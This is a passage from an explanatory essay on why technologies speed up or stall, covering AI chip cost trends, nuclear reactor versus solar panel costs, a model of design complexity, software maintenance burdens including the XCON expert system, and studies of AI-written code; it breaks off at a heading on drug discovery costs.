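More recently, manufacturers have combined several pieces of silicon in one package. The H100 is close to the largest area that a chipmaking machine can print at once, about 860 square millimeters. Nvidia's B200, from 2024, therefore joins two pieces of silicon. It has 208 billion transistors, 2.6 times as many as the H100, though each piece has only 1.3 times as many. Packaging also puts fast memory right beside the processor, which matters because chips are often idle until data arrives. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, a measure that includes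 memory and the links between chips, grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

By 2025 the combined gains were outpacing Moore's law. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* estimates that the computing performance a dollar buys grew by 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. The estimate multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so lowering precision does not in itself count as an improvement. It uses manufacturers' advertised performance, which real programs seldom reach.

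Progress was also uneven. Performance per dollar grew only 6 percent a year from early 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. Someone who checked the trend in the summer of 2024 could easily have called it a plateau. Growth looks steadier over a longer period. Nvidia's GB300, from 2025, costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and has about 200 times the performance, so performance per dollar rose about 37-fold, which is also 49 percent a year.

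Energy efficiency has improved more slowly. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports that leading chips double their performance per watt every two years. For whole AI supercomputers, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found a gain of 34 percent a year, almost entirely from better chips. But the power needs of the largest machines doubled every year, because their owners added chips much faster than the chips improved. Individual chips also use more power, up to 700 watts for the H100 compared with 300 for the P100. Power per square millimeter nearly doubled between the two, whereas under Dennard's rules it would have stayed constant.

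### The physical limits ahead

Lower precision is the source of progress closest to running out. The width of a 4-bit number can be halved only twice more before it reaches a single bit. The 49 percent trend already excludes gains from lower precision, so losing them would not affect it, but developers would notice slower growth in raw operations. The GB300's advantage over the P100 in raw operations is about four times larger than the figure above, because the GB300 can use 4-bit numbers where the P100 needed 16-bit numbers.

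Transistors can shrink further, but not indefinitely. The newest transistors contain sheets of silicon about 5 nanometers thick, or a few dozen layers of atoms. Stacking transistors would fit more into the same area but would also concentrate the heat.

The ultimate limit on energy efficiency is much further away. Thermodynamics requires at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules to erase one bit of information at room temperature. The H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for a 16-bit operation. If that operation erases 1,000 bits, the chip uses about 250,000 times the minimum, which leaves room for 37 years of improvement at 40 percent a year. Ordinary transistors will probably not get near that limit. They still leak current, as Dennard and colleagues described in 1974, so their voltage cannot fall much further unless engineers cool the chips far below room temperature or find a different kind of switch.

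## Why reactors got dearer and solar panels cheaper

Chipmakers kept doubling transistor counts, though each doubling took more research. In France and the United States, by contrast, each new nuclear reactor tended to cost more than the last, even as builders gained experience. Over the same decades, the price of solar panels fell by more than 99 percent. Engineers had expected both technologies to get cheaper with practice. A common explanation for the difference is that a reactor is far more complex than a solar panel, so comparing the two is a useful test of whether complexity slows improvement.

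### The French and American reactors

France had nearly ideal conditions for cheap nuclear power. The state-owned utility, Électricité de France (EDF), ordered standard reactors in large batches, starting from a proven American design by Westinghouse. Regulation was stable and the public had little say. EDF built 58 reactors, which supplied close to 80 percent of the country's electricity by 2000. Grubler (2010), in *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up*, estimated their cost from little-known public records. The table gives the average cost for each reactor series, adjusted for inflation, from Grubler's *The French Pressurized Water Reactor Program* (2012).

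| Series | Reactors | Typical size (megawatts) | Construction period | Months to build | Cost per kilowatt (1998 francs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP0 | 6 | 900 | 1971–1979 | 63 | 4,900 |
| CP1 | 18 | 900 | 1974–1985 | 65 | 5,500 |
| CP2 | 10 | 900 | 1976–1987 | 67 | 6,500 |
| P4 | 8 | 1,330 | 1977–1986 | 78 | 6,900 |
| P'4 | 12 | 1,300 | 1979–1993 | 90 | 8,400 |
| N4 | 4 | 1,500 | 1984–1999 | 126 | 11,000–13,300 |

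Grubler mainly blames design changes for the rise in costs. EDF wanted bigger reactors, French manufacturers wanted to supply more of the parts, and the state's nuclear research agency wanted technological leadership. EDF therefore moved away from the American design in stages, ending with the N4, an entirely French design whose builders could not draw on earlier experience. The changes also made the reactors safer, but Grubler thinks safety accounts for little of the cost increase.

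American reactors became expensive much faster. In *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) compared the overnight costs of 107 plants, which exclude interest during construction. Costs rose by about 115 percent with every doubling of the country's total nuclear capacity. An average over all plants could hide savings within a particular design, so they also looked at the four standard designs that American utilities had built most. Costs rose in all four, and in three the first plant was the cheapest.

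From 1976 to 1987 the cost of a standard Westinghouse plant rose quickly although the reactor stayed the same. Eash-Gates and colleagues split the increase among 61 categories of spending and found that 72 percent came from indirect costs, such as engineering services, supervision and temporary buildings. Builders also installed 40 percent less steel and 50 percent less concrete per hour of work in 1987 than in 1976. Interviews with skilled workers suggested that they were unproductive for 75 percent of their scheduled hours, mostly because of poor management, missing tools and materials, or crews getting in each other's way.

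The problem returned when American companies started building again. At two recent projects, crews placed concrete 8 to 13 times more slowly than the rate in the industry's cost guidelines. The owners of one project, in South Carolina, abandoned it in 2017 after spending $9 billion. The other, two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, had an initial estimate of $14 billion. It took 11 years and cost $35 billion, according to *How China overtook the US in nuclear vitality*.

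### South Korea and China

These two countries' experience may not be typical. In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) objected that earlier studies covered only 26 percent of the reactors built between 1960 and 2010. They collected costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 percent of all ever built, and concluded that nuclear power had no inherent tendency to become more expensive. Their main counterexample was South Korea, where costs had fallen.

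Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) disagreed in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*. They pointed out that South Korea was the only one of the seven countries where costs had fallen in recent decades, and that its figures came from the country's nuclear utility, without an independent audit. They also objected to using overnight costs, which exclude interest and therefore much of the cost of delays. If a builder spends evenly over the project and borrows at 7 percent, interest adds about 20 percent to the cost of a five-year project and 45 percent to that of a ten-year one.

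The French figures are also disputed. Escobar-Rangel and Lévêque (2015), in *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power*, used accounts from France's national audit office and found a smaller increase than earlier studies had. They found that costs fell as EDF repeated reactors of the same size and type, but in Grubler's estimates costs rose by a third across the three 900-megawatt series. Koomey and colleagues say the audit office left out €10 billion of engineering and labor costs. This omission would make the whole program look too cheap, but it would change the trend only if the missing costs were mostly for the later reactors. Both sides agree that the last French reactors cost more than the first.

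China is now a more important counterexample than South Korea. Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?*, found that construction costs there halved by the early 2000s and have stayed roughly level since. They credit domestic suppliers, stable regulation, cheap state financing and good project management. Some Chinese-made components cost half as much as imported ones, and builders usually finish a reactor in five or six years.

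Independent checks on Chinese costs are scarce, but accounting alone can't explain so large a difference. The ten reactors that China approved in April 2025 should cost $27 billion, or $2.7 billion each, according to Energy Connects' *China Approves 10 New Reactors in Nuclear Power Ramp-Up* (2025). Vogtle's reactors cost $17.5 billion each. Even at twice the estimate, a Chinese reactor would cost less than a third as much. Investment in Chinese nuclear construction reached a record 161 billion yuan in 2025 (Caixin, *China's Nuclear Power Investment Hits Record in 2025*, 2026). Reactors evidently don't have to get more expensive. But even in China, reactor costs have been flat for about twenty years, while solar power has become many times cheaper.

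### Solar panels and batteries

In 2019 dollars, solar panels cost roughly $100 per watt of capacity in the mid-1970s and less than 40 cents in 2019. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) reports that their cost has fallen more than a thousandfold since they were first used commercially in 1958.

Official forecasters kept expecting the fall in solar costs to slow down. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections for 2010 to 2020 from nine teams whose models inform climate policy. On average, the teams projected that the investment cost of solar systems would fall by 2.6 percent a year, and none projected as much as 6 percent. Costs actually fell by 15 percent a year. Over ten years, the average projected rate would cut costs by 23 percent, and the actual rate by 80 percent. The modelers did not intend these projections as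 predictions, since each depended on assumptions about policy. But even the scenarios with the strongest climate policies and fastest technical progress overestimated costs.

Modelers built a plateau into many of the models. In these models, cheaper panels lead to more installations, and more installations make panels cheaper, so a model without limits may project solar power being installed at an impossible speed. To prevent this, modelers limited the speed of installation or set a minimum cost. Actual costs repeatedly fell below these minimums, and Way and colleagues know of no evidence that supports setting one. A forecast published in 2010 that extended the experience curve came much closer to the real cost in 2020.

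Electricity from new large solar plants cost $44 per megawatt-hour in 2025, the same as in 2024. In *Renewable power generation costs in 2025*, a report for the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), Dardour, Ayres and Zamora (2026) expect costs to fall further up to 2035, but more slowly than before.

Under the experience curve, costs fall more slowly as capacity takes longer to double. Solar generation grew by 44 percent a year for thirty years, doubling every 1.9 years. By the end of 2025 the world had about 2,400 gigawatts of solar capacity, and IRENA counted more than 500 gigawatts of additions that year. If additions stayed at 500 gigawatts a year, the next doubling would take almost five years. With a 20 percent saving per doubling, costs would then fall by about 4.5 percent a year instead of 11. The price of electricity also includes land, installation and interest, which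 cheaper panels do not reduce much.

Battery prices fell from $1,474 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to $108 in 2025, according to McKerracher of the research firm BloombergNEF. The firm expected them to drop another 3 percent in 2026, according to EVXL's *Global EV Battery Prices to Drop 3% in 2026, BloombergNEF Forecasts* (2025). Instead they rose 5 percent after inflation, to $117, only the second increase since 2010. Kothari's *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time* attributes the rise to tariffs, taxes and strong demand for grid-storage batteries. BloombergNEF expects prices to fall again in 2027, according to 陆 (2026) in *全球储能电池组价格上涨23%，明年还有多少降本空间？* One year of high demand is weak evidence about the technology, but it shows that prices can make technical progress look faster or slower than it is.

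### A model of complexity

McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, worked out how links between parts could slow progress. Their model technology has *n* components, and its total cost is the sum of theirs. Changing one component affects the costs of *d* components, counting itself. Improvement comes from repeating four steps:

1. Pick a component at random.
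2. Find the *d* components that a change to it affects.
3. Draw a new random cost for each of them.
4. Keep the redesign if these components now cost less in total. Otherwise, go back to the old design.

In the simplest case, no component affects any other, so *d* = 1. Suppose a redesigned component is equally likely to have any cost between 0 and 1. If it now costs *c*, the chance that a random redesign is cheaper is also *c*, and a successful redesign halves the cost on average. The expected change per attempt is therefore

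Δc ≈ −c × c/2 = −c²/2

which makes cost fall in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is the number of attempts. Each success saves the same percentage on average, but successes become rarer as the design gets better.

Links between components make successes rarer still. A redesign that changes three components needs all three new costs to be low at once, and the chance of that is proportional to *c*³. Halving the cost makes the next success half as likely when *d* = 1 but only an eighth as likely when *d* = 3. The model also has a parameter *γ* for the difficulty of improving a single component. Among all possible versions of a component, the share that cost less than some small amount *c* is proportional to *c* to the power *γ*. In general, after many attempts,

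cost ∝ t^(−1/(γd))

The table shows what this means when *γ* = 1.

| Components affected by each change, d | Fall in cost from ten times as many attempts | Attempts needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10-fold | 2 times as many |
| 2 | 3.2-fold | 4 times as many |
| 3 | 2.2-fold | 8 times as many |
| 5 | 1.6-fold | 32 times as many |
| 10 | 1.3-fold | 1,024 times as many |

The exponent doesn't depend on the total number of components, so a machine with a million parts can improve as quickly in the long run as one with ten, provided each change affects the same number of parts in both. This is why modular design helps. If engineers can rearrange a product so that each change affects one component instead of three, ten times as many attempts will cut its cost by a factor of 10 instead of 2.2.

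Complexity slows progress in this model but never stops it. This result depends on the assumption that component costs can fall arbitrarily close to zero. Real components need some material and energy, so the model cannot show whether the cost of a particular technology has a lower limit.

A technology could seem to stall and then recover if some of its components have more links than others. The component that is hardest to improve eventually makes up most of the cost. Total cost can then stay flat for a long time until a rare improvement to that component brings it down sharply.

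McNerney and colleagues proposed testing the model by comparing maps of the links between parts in different products with how fast those products improved, but they did not carry out the test. They also acknowledged that the model simplifies design, since real engineers learn from earlier attempts instead of guessing at random and can change which parts depend on each other.

The model can explain why reactors might improve slowly, but not why they became more expensive, because it discards every redesign that raises costs. French planners accepted such redesigns for other reasons. So did Westinghouse, whose newer reactor, the AP1000, relies on natural air flow for emergency cooling. That required separating the steel and concrete layers of the containment building, the airtight structure around the reactor. Because the layers could no longer support each other, the steel had to be five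 times as thick. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that the thicker steel was the largest cause of the building's rising cost after 1987. Changing one part did force changes to another, but Westinghouse was designing for safety and simplicity as well as cost.

### Regulation, building sites and size

Safety rules, which many people blame for the cost of reactors, appear to explain only part of it. Eash-Gates and colleagues attribute roughly 30 percent of the increase in the containment building's cost from 1976 to 2017 to direct interference from safety oversight, such as inspections that interrupted work. Another 40 percent or so came from other problems on site, and the rest from design changes. The true share for safety may be higher, because safety was also one reason for the new design. It may also differ for the rest of the plant, since the building's direct costs were only 3 to 4 percent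 of the total. Regulation clearly mattered in the United States, but French costs more than doubled under stable rules.

Construction on site seems to matter at least as much. Solar manufacturers can control conditions in their factories and repeat the same steps every day, while reactor builders work with different ground, suppliers and workers at every site. Prefabrication alone does not solve the problem. Westinghouse designed the AP1000 around large factory-made sections, but workers still had to weld them together and install pipes and cables, and productivity did not improve. Factory-made sections are not modules in McNerney's sense if each still has to fit closely with its neighbors.

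Reactors are also very large. Koomey and colleagues distinguish between savings from making each unit bigger, which reactor builders pursued, and savings from making more units, which solar companies pursued. At about 500 watts per panel, the solar capacity added in 2025 is about a billion panels. The small number of reactors cannot be the whole explanation, because going from one reactor to 58 is almost six doublings. If each doubling had cut costs by 20 percent, the last reactor would have cost about a quarter as much as the first. Slow feedback may have done more harm. EDF had already begun building three other series when it finished its first in 1979, so their designers could not learn from the complete results.

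Solar panels and reactors differ in all these ways at once, so comparing them cannot separate the causes. The explanations also overlap. If every change needs new approval from regulators, for example, a small redesign affects much more of the project, which is what a higher *d* means.

### Fast and slow trials in AI

The nearest equivalent of a reactor in AI is a large pretraining run. It occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, so a developer can afford few such runs. Engineers must choose the training data, the structure of the network and the size of each adjustment during training before the run begins. These choices depend on one another, and a mistake that appears only at full size is expensive to correct. The data centers are also big construction projects and, like reactors, are exposed to delays on site.

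Much of the other work is more like making solar panels. Researchers can test an idea on a small model within hours or days and drop it if it fails. They can start reinforcement learning many times from the same pretrained model. Factories make the chips in large numbers, and a better model can replace the old one for every user at once, whereas lessons from a new reactor do little to improve reactors already built. Most of OpenAI's recent gains have come from this later training, which is consistent with the idea that cheap, fast trials matter. But the company may also have put more effort there, so this is weak evidence.

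McNerney's model describes the choices engineers make by trial and error better than it describes the training of a neural network. A network's output depends on billions of adjustable numbers that all interact, which might suggest an enormous *d*. But training calculates which way to move each number to reduce the error and then adjusts them all together, rather than changing them at random. Nobody has measured how strongly the engineers' choices depend on one another, so the model can't be used to forecast AI progress.

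Small trials help only if their results hold at full size. American reactor builders learned this at great expense. Costs fell for the demonstration reactors of the 1950s and early 1960s, which produced at most about 200 megawatts, and again for the plants of 600 to 800 megawatts that utilities ordered in the mid-1960s. As Koomey and colleagues point out, utilities could infer very little from this about what a 1,000-megawatt reactor would cost after 1970. AI developers who rely on small models take a similar risk, but they can find out within months whether they were right.

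## Whether layers of software slow progress

AI developers build on a great deal of software that they did not write. A researcher typically describes a new model in the programming language Python, using a library such as PyTorch. The library hands the arithmetic to code written for a particular kind of chip, and that code relies on an operating system. Each of these is an abstraction layer, a level of a system that lets its users ignore how the levels beneath it work. Some programmers think that piling up layers slows progress and could eventually stop it. Their argument runs as follows:

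1. Programmers build new systems on top of old layers and seldom replace them.
2. The layers hide their workings imperfectly, so a problem in one causes trouble in others.
3. Fewer people understand the lower layers, because most jobs no longer require it.
4. Upkeep therefore takes a growing share of programmers' time and leaves less for anything new.

A growing upkeep burden can produce a real plateau. Suppose a company has 100 programmers, each of whom can either write 10 modules a year or keep 50 existing ones working. With *S* modules in use, *S*/50 programmers are busy with upkeep and the rest write new modules, so

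dS/dt = 10 × (100 − S/50) = 1,000 − 0.2S

The company has about 3,160 modules after five years, when 63 of its programmers do upkeep, and about 4,320 after ten years, when 86 do. The total approaches a limit of 5,000, at which upkeep would occupy every programmer and nobody could write new modules. The company can raise this limit by hiring, by retiring old modules or by making upkeep take less work. The argument for a stall therefore depends on upkeep continuing to take a lot of work, and the evidence on that point is the most disputed.

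### Leaks, upkeep and lost knowledge

The programmer Joel Spolsky's *The Law of Leaky Abstractions* (Joel on Software, 2002) is the best-known account of why layers fail to hide what is beneath them. One example is TCP, the set of rules that most internet programs use to send data. The layer below it, IP, may lose pieces of a message or deliver them out of order. TCP requests missing pieces again and puts everything in order, so a programmer can treat the connection as reliable. But TCP can't repair a broken cable, and it becomes very slow on an overloaded network.

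Databases have the same problem. A programmer states which records to find, and the database is supposed to work out how to find them. But one request can run thousands of times slower than another with the same meaning, and to fix it the programmer has to learn how the database searches. Spolsky concludes that abstractions save time working but not time learning. In his first programming internship, he needed one thin book about the language C. By 2002 he needed eleven other languages and tools, and still had to know C.

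Old software also needs work when nothing in it is broken, because the world around it changes. In *Laws of Software Evolution Revisited*, the computer scientist Meir Lehman traces this idea to a 1968 study of programming and later research on OS/360, an IBM operating system. By 1996 he had eight laws. According to one, a program becomes less and less satisfactory unless people keep adapting it. According to another, a program's complexity increases as it changes "unless work is done to maintain or reduce it."

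Under the law of increasing complexity, programmers can keep a system from growing more complex by doing extra work. *The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution* (Herraiz, 2013) reprints the 1974 version of the first law, which says that a system keeps changing until replacing or restructuring it becomes cheaper. Later tests have not supported every law. Across successive versions of 30 open-source web applications, the programs kept changing and growing, but the law of increasing complexity did not hold.

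Niklaus Wirth, who designed the Pascal programming language, complained in *A Plea for Lean Software* (1995) that software was slowing down more quickly than hardware was speeding up. This became known as Wirth's law, though Wirth credited it to Martin Reiser. A text editor that had once fitted into 8,000 bytes of memory needed about 100 times as much by then. This kind of waste is different from a stall in progress. Wasteful layers of software use up some of the gains from better chips, but they can also let programmers produce more in the same time.

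Jonathan Blow, a video game designer, went further in a 2019 talk, published as *Transcript of Preventing the collapse of civilization* (2021), arguing that software was already in decline and that faster hardware was hiding it. His main concern was that programmers who never work with the lower layers lose the ability to do so, and that each generation passes on less than it knew. He repeated a story from the chip designer Robert Colwell, who found that many chips from Texas Instruments did not work properly. The company already knew, and explained that the young engineers who had replaced the experts behind the first generation of the chips did not know to ask how a change in packaging would affect voltage spikes.

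Blow's evidence that programmers now achieve less is weaker. He says Ken Thompson wrote the first version of the Unix operating system in three weeks, while companies such as Facebook employ thousands of engineers, yet their products barely change from year to year. His comparison counts only changes users can see. Much of the work at such a company goes into serving more people, blocking attacks and selling advertisements. Thompson's Unix also did far less than a modern operating system.

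Blow's example of needless complexity is better. Microsoft publishes a program with more than 7,000 lines of code that reports where certain files are on a computer. Blow wrote a replacement with about 500 lines and thought that two lines should have been enough. But his replacement also shows that a programmer who understands a layer can sometimes remove most of its complexity. The faulty chips reflected a real loss of knowledge, but transistor counts kept doubling.

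### Why programmers use layers anyway

One reply is that programmers would manage much less without layers. Coding Horror's *All Abstractions Are Failed Abstractions* accepts that nearly all abstractions leak but calls the observation "rather inane", because without abstractions all code would be interdependent and impossible to maintain. In terms of McNerney's model of design complexity, a good layer reduces the number of parts that each change affects, and a leak increases it again. A leaky layer can still be much better than none. Spolsky himself grants that abstractions let programmers handle "new orders of complexity", such as graphical interfaces and networks.

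Layers also let many people share the cost of one piece of work. Brooks (1986) observes in *No Silver Bullet* that if *n* users run copies of the same program, its developers are in effect *n* times as productive. In 1960 the buyer of a $2 million computer might have paid another $250,000 for a custom payroll program. By the 1980s an office computer cost $50,000, and its buyers adapted their payroll procedures to a ready-made package instead. AI researchers share PyTorch in the same way. Most of them could not write its lowest levels and do not need to.

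Language models run on many layers of software and still improved very quickly, which counts against the idea that such layers prevent progress. Blow anticipated part of this objection. He agreed that machine learning had improved but called it a small, fairly simple piece of software that depends on fast hardware. In a phone app that alters faces, he said, the code that loads the picture and responds to the user is much larger and more troublesome than the machine learning code that impresses people. He may be right, but his example suggests that a technology can advance rapidly while most of the code around it remains a mess.

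### How much a better tool can save

Brooks, who had managed the development of OS/360, divided the difficulty of programming into two kinds. Essential complexity comes from the problem itself. Programmers must decide exactly what the program should do, and design and test a set of ideas for doing it. Accidental complexity comes from the tools, such as a clumsy language or a long wait for the computer. He counted much of the work of fitting a program to other people's systems as essential, because redesigning the program alone cannot remove it.

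If accidental work is a fraction *f* of the total, a tool that eliminates all of it leaves 1 − *f* of the work. The greatest possible speedup is therefore

1 / (1 − f)

| Accidental share of the work, f | Greatest possible speedup |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 98% | 50 times |

Brooks argued from this that no single invention would make programmers ten times as productive within a decade. An invention could do so only if accidental work took up at least nine-tenths of their time, and he doubted that it still took up that much.

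The formula also shows why later layers may help less than earlier ones. According to Brooks, most observers credited high-level languages, which spare programmers from writing instructions for a specific machine, with at least a fivefold gain in productivity. If so, at least 80 of every 100 hours of earlier work were accidental, and at most 20 hours remained. Even if half of those were accidental too, a perfect tool could save at most another 10 hours.

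This limit applies to the work that tools can save, not to how much software people can eventually write. Brooks expected a tenfold improvement from steady effort on many fronts. The limit also assumes that people must do the essential work. He thought AI would not change that, because the hard part of programming is deciding what to say, and a better way of saying it helps only a little. The AI of 1986 could not help make those decisions. A model that can propose a design, write the tests and correct its own mistakes takes over some of the essential work as well. The formula still applies, but *f* is now the share of all the work that the model can do, which can keep rising as models improve.

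### XCON and its thousands of rules

AI has already had one boom in which upkeep became a serious problem. The leading AI products of the 1980s were expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. The best known was XCON, originally called R1, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). DEC's customers could choose from so many components that some orders included incompatible parts or lacked essential ones. A typical system had about 90 components, according to McDermott's *The Formative Years*. XCON corrected the order and worked out where each part should go. DEC began using the program regularly in January 1980.

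XCON was a commercial success, but it kept growing. By 1986 it had processed about 80,000 orders with an accuracy of 95 to 98 percent. Estimates of what it saved DEC range from about $7 million to $25 million a year.

| When | Rules in XCON |
|---|---|
| Delivery to DEC, 1980 | about 750 |
| About a year later | about 1,000 |
| About 1984 | 2,500 |
| 1987 | 6,200 |

The early figures come from *R1 And Beyond* by Polit, an AI researcher at DEC, and the last from *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* by Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987). About half the rules changed every year, which by 1987 meant about 3,100 rules, four times as many as the whole program had contained when DEC received it. Soloway and colleagues report that XCON still performed satisfactorily but was becoming harder to change.

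The difficulty was that the rules affected one another. Each rule had the form "if these conditions hold, do this", and all worked on the same description of an order. Suppose an engineer adds a rule that inserts a controller whenever an order includes a certain disk drive. The controller may take the last free slot in a cabinet, leaving no room for a part that another rule adds. It may also trigger a rule the engineer has never read. Going from 750 rules to 6,200 raised the number of pairs that might interfere from about 280,000 to 19 million. Most pairs never interfered, but the engineer had to know which ones could.

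Individual rules were also hard to interpret. Yen, Juang and MacGregor note in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability* that the purpose of each rule in a large expert system was usually not well specified. A small demonstration would not have revealed this problem. Teknowledge, a leading expert-system company, used to show customers a program that chose wines with about 40 rules, according to Software Memories' *AI memories*.

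DEC's engineers found XCON hard to take over. Most of the first maintenance group were not AI specialists, and none knew the language it was written in. They needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon. DEC later set up a 14-week training course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

Some of this burden came from outside the program, because DEC kept changing its products and XCON had to keep up. But a program that the telephone company AT&T built to configure its own equipment suggests that DEC could have avoided part of the burden. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) reports that some of AT&T's products changed almost as fast as DEC's. AT&T's program stored facts about the products separately from the procedures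 that used them, in a language that automatically flagged many contradictions. Product experts could read the result with a little help, and it was much easier to update.

Wright and colleagues were describing their own system and did not compare hours of work, but their experience suggests that rapid change was not the only reason XCON was so expensive to maintain. DEC reached the same conclusion. It divided the rules into modules so that each engineer could specialize, and it developed a new language, RIME, for XCON's successor.

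### How the expert-system boom ended

Upkeep was one cause of the AI slump of the late 1980s. Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, traced commercial systems listed in a 1987 catalog. By 1992 most had fallen into disuse, while about a third were thriving. The main reasons for the failures were that users did not accept the systems, developers left, companies had trouble moving from development to maintenance, and company priorities changed. Poor technical performance and missed economic targets were generally not to blame.

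Two of these causes closely fit the argument about layers, while the other two could have ended almost any software project. When the developers of an expert system leave, they take with them the knowledge of how its rules interact, and their successors discover that it is missing when they have to maintain the system.

Money also ran out for reasons unrelated to rules. Many AI companies sold computers designed to run Lisp, the preferred language of American AI researchers, and the market for these machines collapsed in 1987 as cheaper general-purpose workstations caught up. The US military's Strategic Computing Initiative stopped new spending on AI the following year. In a review of 1989, the trade newsletter Expert Systems Strategies reported that most vendors of Lisp machines and expert-system tools had struggled for three years. But makers of ordinary computers were doing fine and hoped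 expert systems would help them sell more hardware in the 1990s. Many customers were evidently running their expert systems on these cheaper computers instead of Lisp machines.

AI eventually progressed through neural networks, which learn from examples. An expert system needs an expert who can explain their work and an engineer who can turn the explanation into rules. With a neural network, if a company changes its products, engineers can train the network on new orders without first finding every affected rule. This approach needed far more data and computing power than DEC had in 1980, and it took decades to become dominant in the field.

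AI systems that learn from data are still complex. Engineers must collect the data and check the results, and they cannot read a trained network the way they could read one of XCON's rules. But they no longer have to write every piece of a system's knowledge by hand. The difficulty of maintaining rules limited only one method of building AI. Someone who extrapolated XCON's maintenance costs to AI as a whole would have been right about the next few years but badly wrong in the long run.

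### Code written by AI

Language models now write much of the software that people have to maintain. They could make maintenance easier by explaining unfamiliar layers and repairing old code, but they could also produce code faster than anyone can understand it.

The best early experiment came from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each one. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed. The programmers had expected AI to save 24 percent of their time, and afterward they still believed it had saved 20 percent.

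These were large, mature projects with high standards and a lot of unwritten knowledge, where AI should have the most trouble if the argument about layers is right. But the trial was small and tested the tools of early 2025. In February 2026 METR published results from a second round. Programmers from the first round now took an estimated 18 percent less time to finish tasks with AI than without it (confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more). For new recruits the estimate was 4 percent less (15 percent less to 9 percent more).

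Neither result rules out zero benefit, but METR thought the true benefit was probably larger. Between 30 and 50 percent of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The experiment was therefore missing many of the tasks where AI helped most, so METR decided to redesign it.

Speed on a single task does not show what happens to the code later. In March 2026 METR reported that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed a standard benchmark's automated tests. The changes came from models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. A program can pass its tests and still be hard to read or break something the tests do not cover.

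*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared about 800 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, an AI programming tool, with similar projects that had not. The adopters produced much more code at first, but the increase disappeared after about two months. Warnings from automatic code checkers rose by about 30 percent and a measure of code complexity by about 40 percent, and both stayed high. The researchers also found that the added complexity slowed later work. This is the clearest evidence that AI can add complexity faster than programmers remove it, although the adopters were not chosen at random and may have differed in other ways.

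A randomized experiment with 151 participants, 95 percent of them professional programmers, found no such harm. In *Echoes of AI* (Borg and colleagues, 2025), some participants added a feature to a web application, either with or without AI. Others then extended that code without AI and without knowing how it had been written. They worked about as fast on the AI-assisted code as on the rest. However, the task was small, and each program went through only one round of changes, whereas XCON's problems built up over years.

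All these studies cover models that were out of date by December 2026, and the amount of AI-written code has since grown greatly. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

Anthropic's engineers probably did not also get 45 times as much done. By Brooks's formula, that would require AI to have taken over at least 98 percent of the work they did in 2024, including deciding what to build and checking whether it works. Some of the code probably replaces earlier code or serves a single experiment. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, because needless complexity raises the count too.

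Writing code faster does not alone prevent a plateau either. If the 100 programmers in the earlier example wrote modules 45 times as fast but upkeep took as much work as before, the ceiling would still be 5,000 modules. The company would come within 5 percent of it in four months instead of fifteen years. AI has to reduce the work of upkeep to raise the ceiling. The programmers in METR's second round were fixing and extending mature software, so its results bear on upkeep. If AI cut the time needed for all upkeep by 18 percent, the ceiling would rise by about 22 percent, to 6,100 modules. That gain is modest and based on an uncertain estimate for the tools of 2025.

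Up to 2025, AI probably added complexity to many open-source projects faster than it helped manage it. It is unknown whether this was still true in late 2026, because no comparable study has followed the newer models through years of maintenance. Based on Anthropic's figures, a severe maintenance problem at the company looks unlikely so far. If every new line had needed as much human attention as a line did in 2024, its engineers could not have kept adding code at the rate those figures show for long.

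## Falling output per researcher in drugs and science

Drug researchers also got much better tools, but new drugs became far more expensive to find. Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of industry research halved about every nine years. At that rate, a dollar of research in 2010 yielded about a hundredth as many new drugs as in 1950. Jack Scannell and three colleagues described the trend in 2012 and called it Eroom's law, after "Moore" spelled backward.

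In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) list some of the improvements that should have made drugs cheaper. In the 1980s and 1990s, the number of druglike molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold. DNA sequencing has become more than a billion times faster since the 1970s.

According to Scannell, in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, new drug approvals stayed at about 20 to 30 a year until around 2010 because companies kept spending more. Chipmakers also raised their research spending, but their products improved exponentially. In the early 1960s the drug industry's profits were about twice its research spending. By the early 2020s research spending was larger than profits, so drug companies had much less room to keep raising it.

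### Why drugs became so expensive to find

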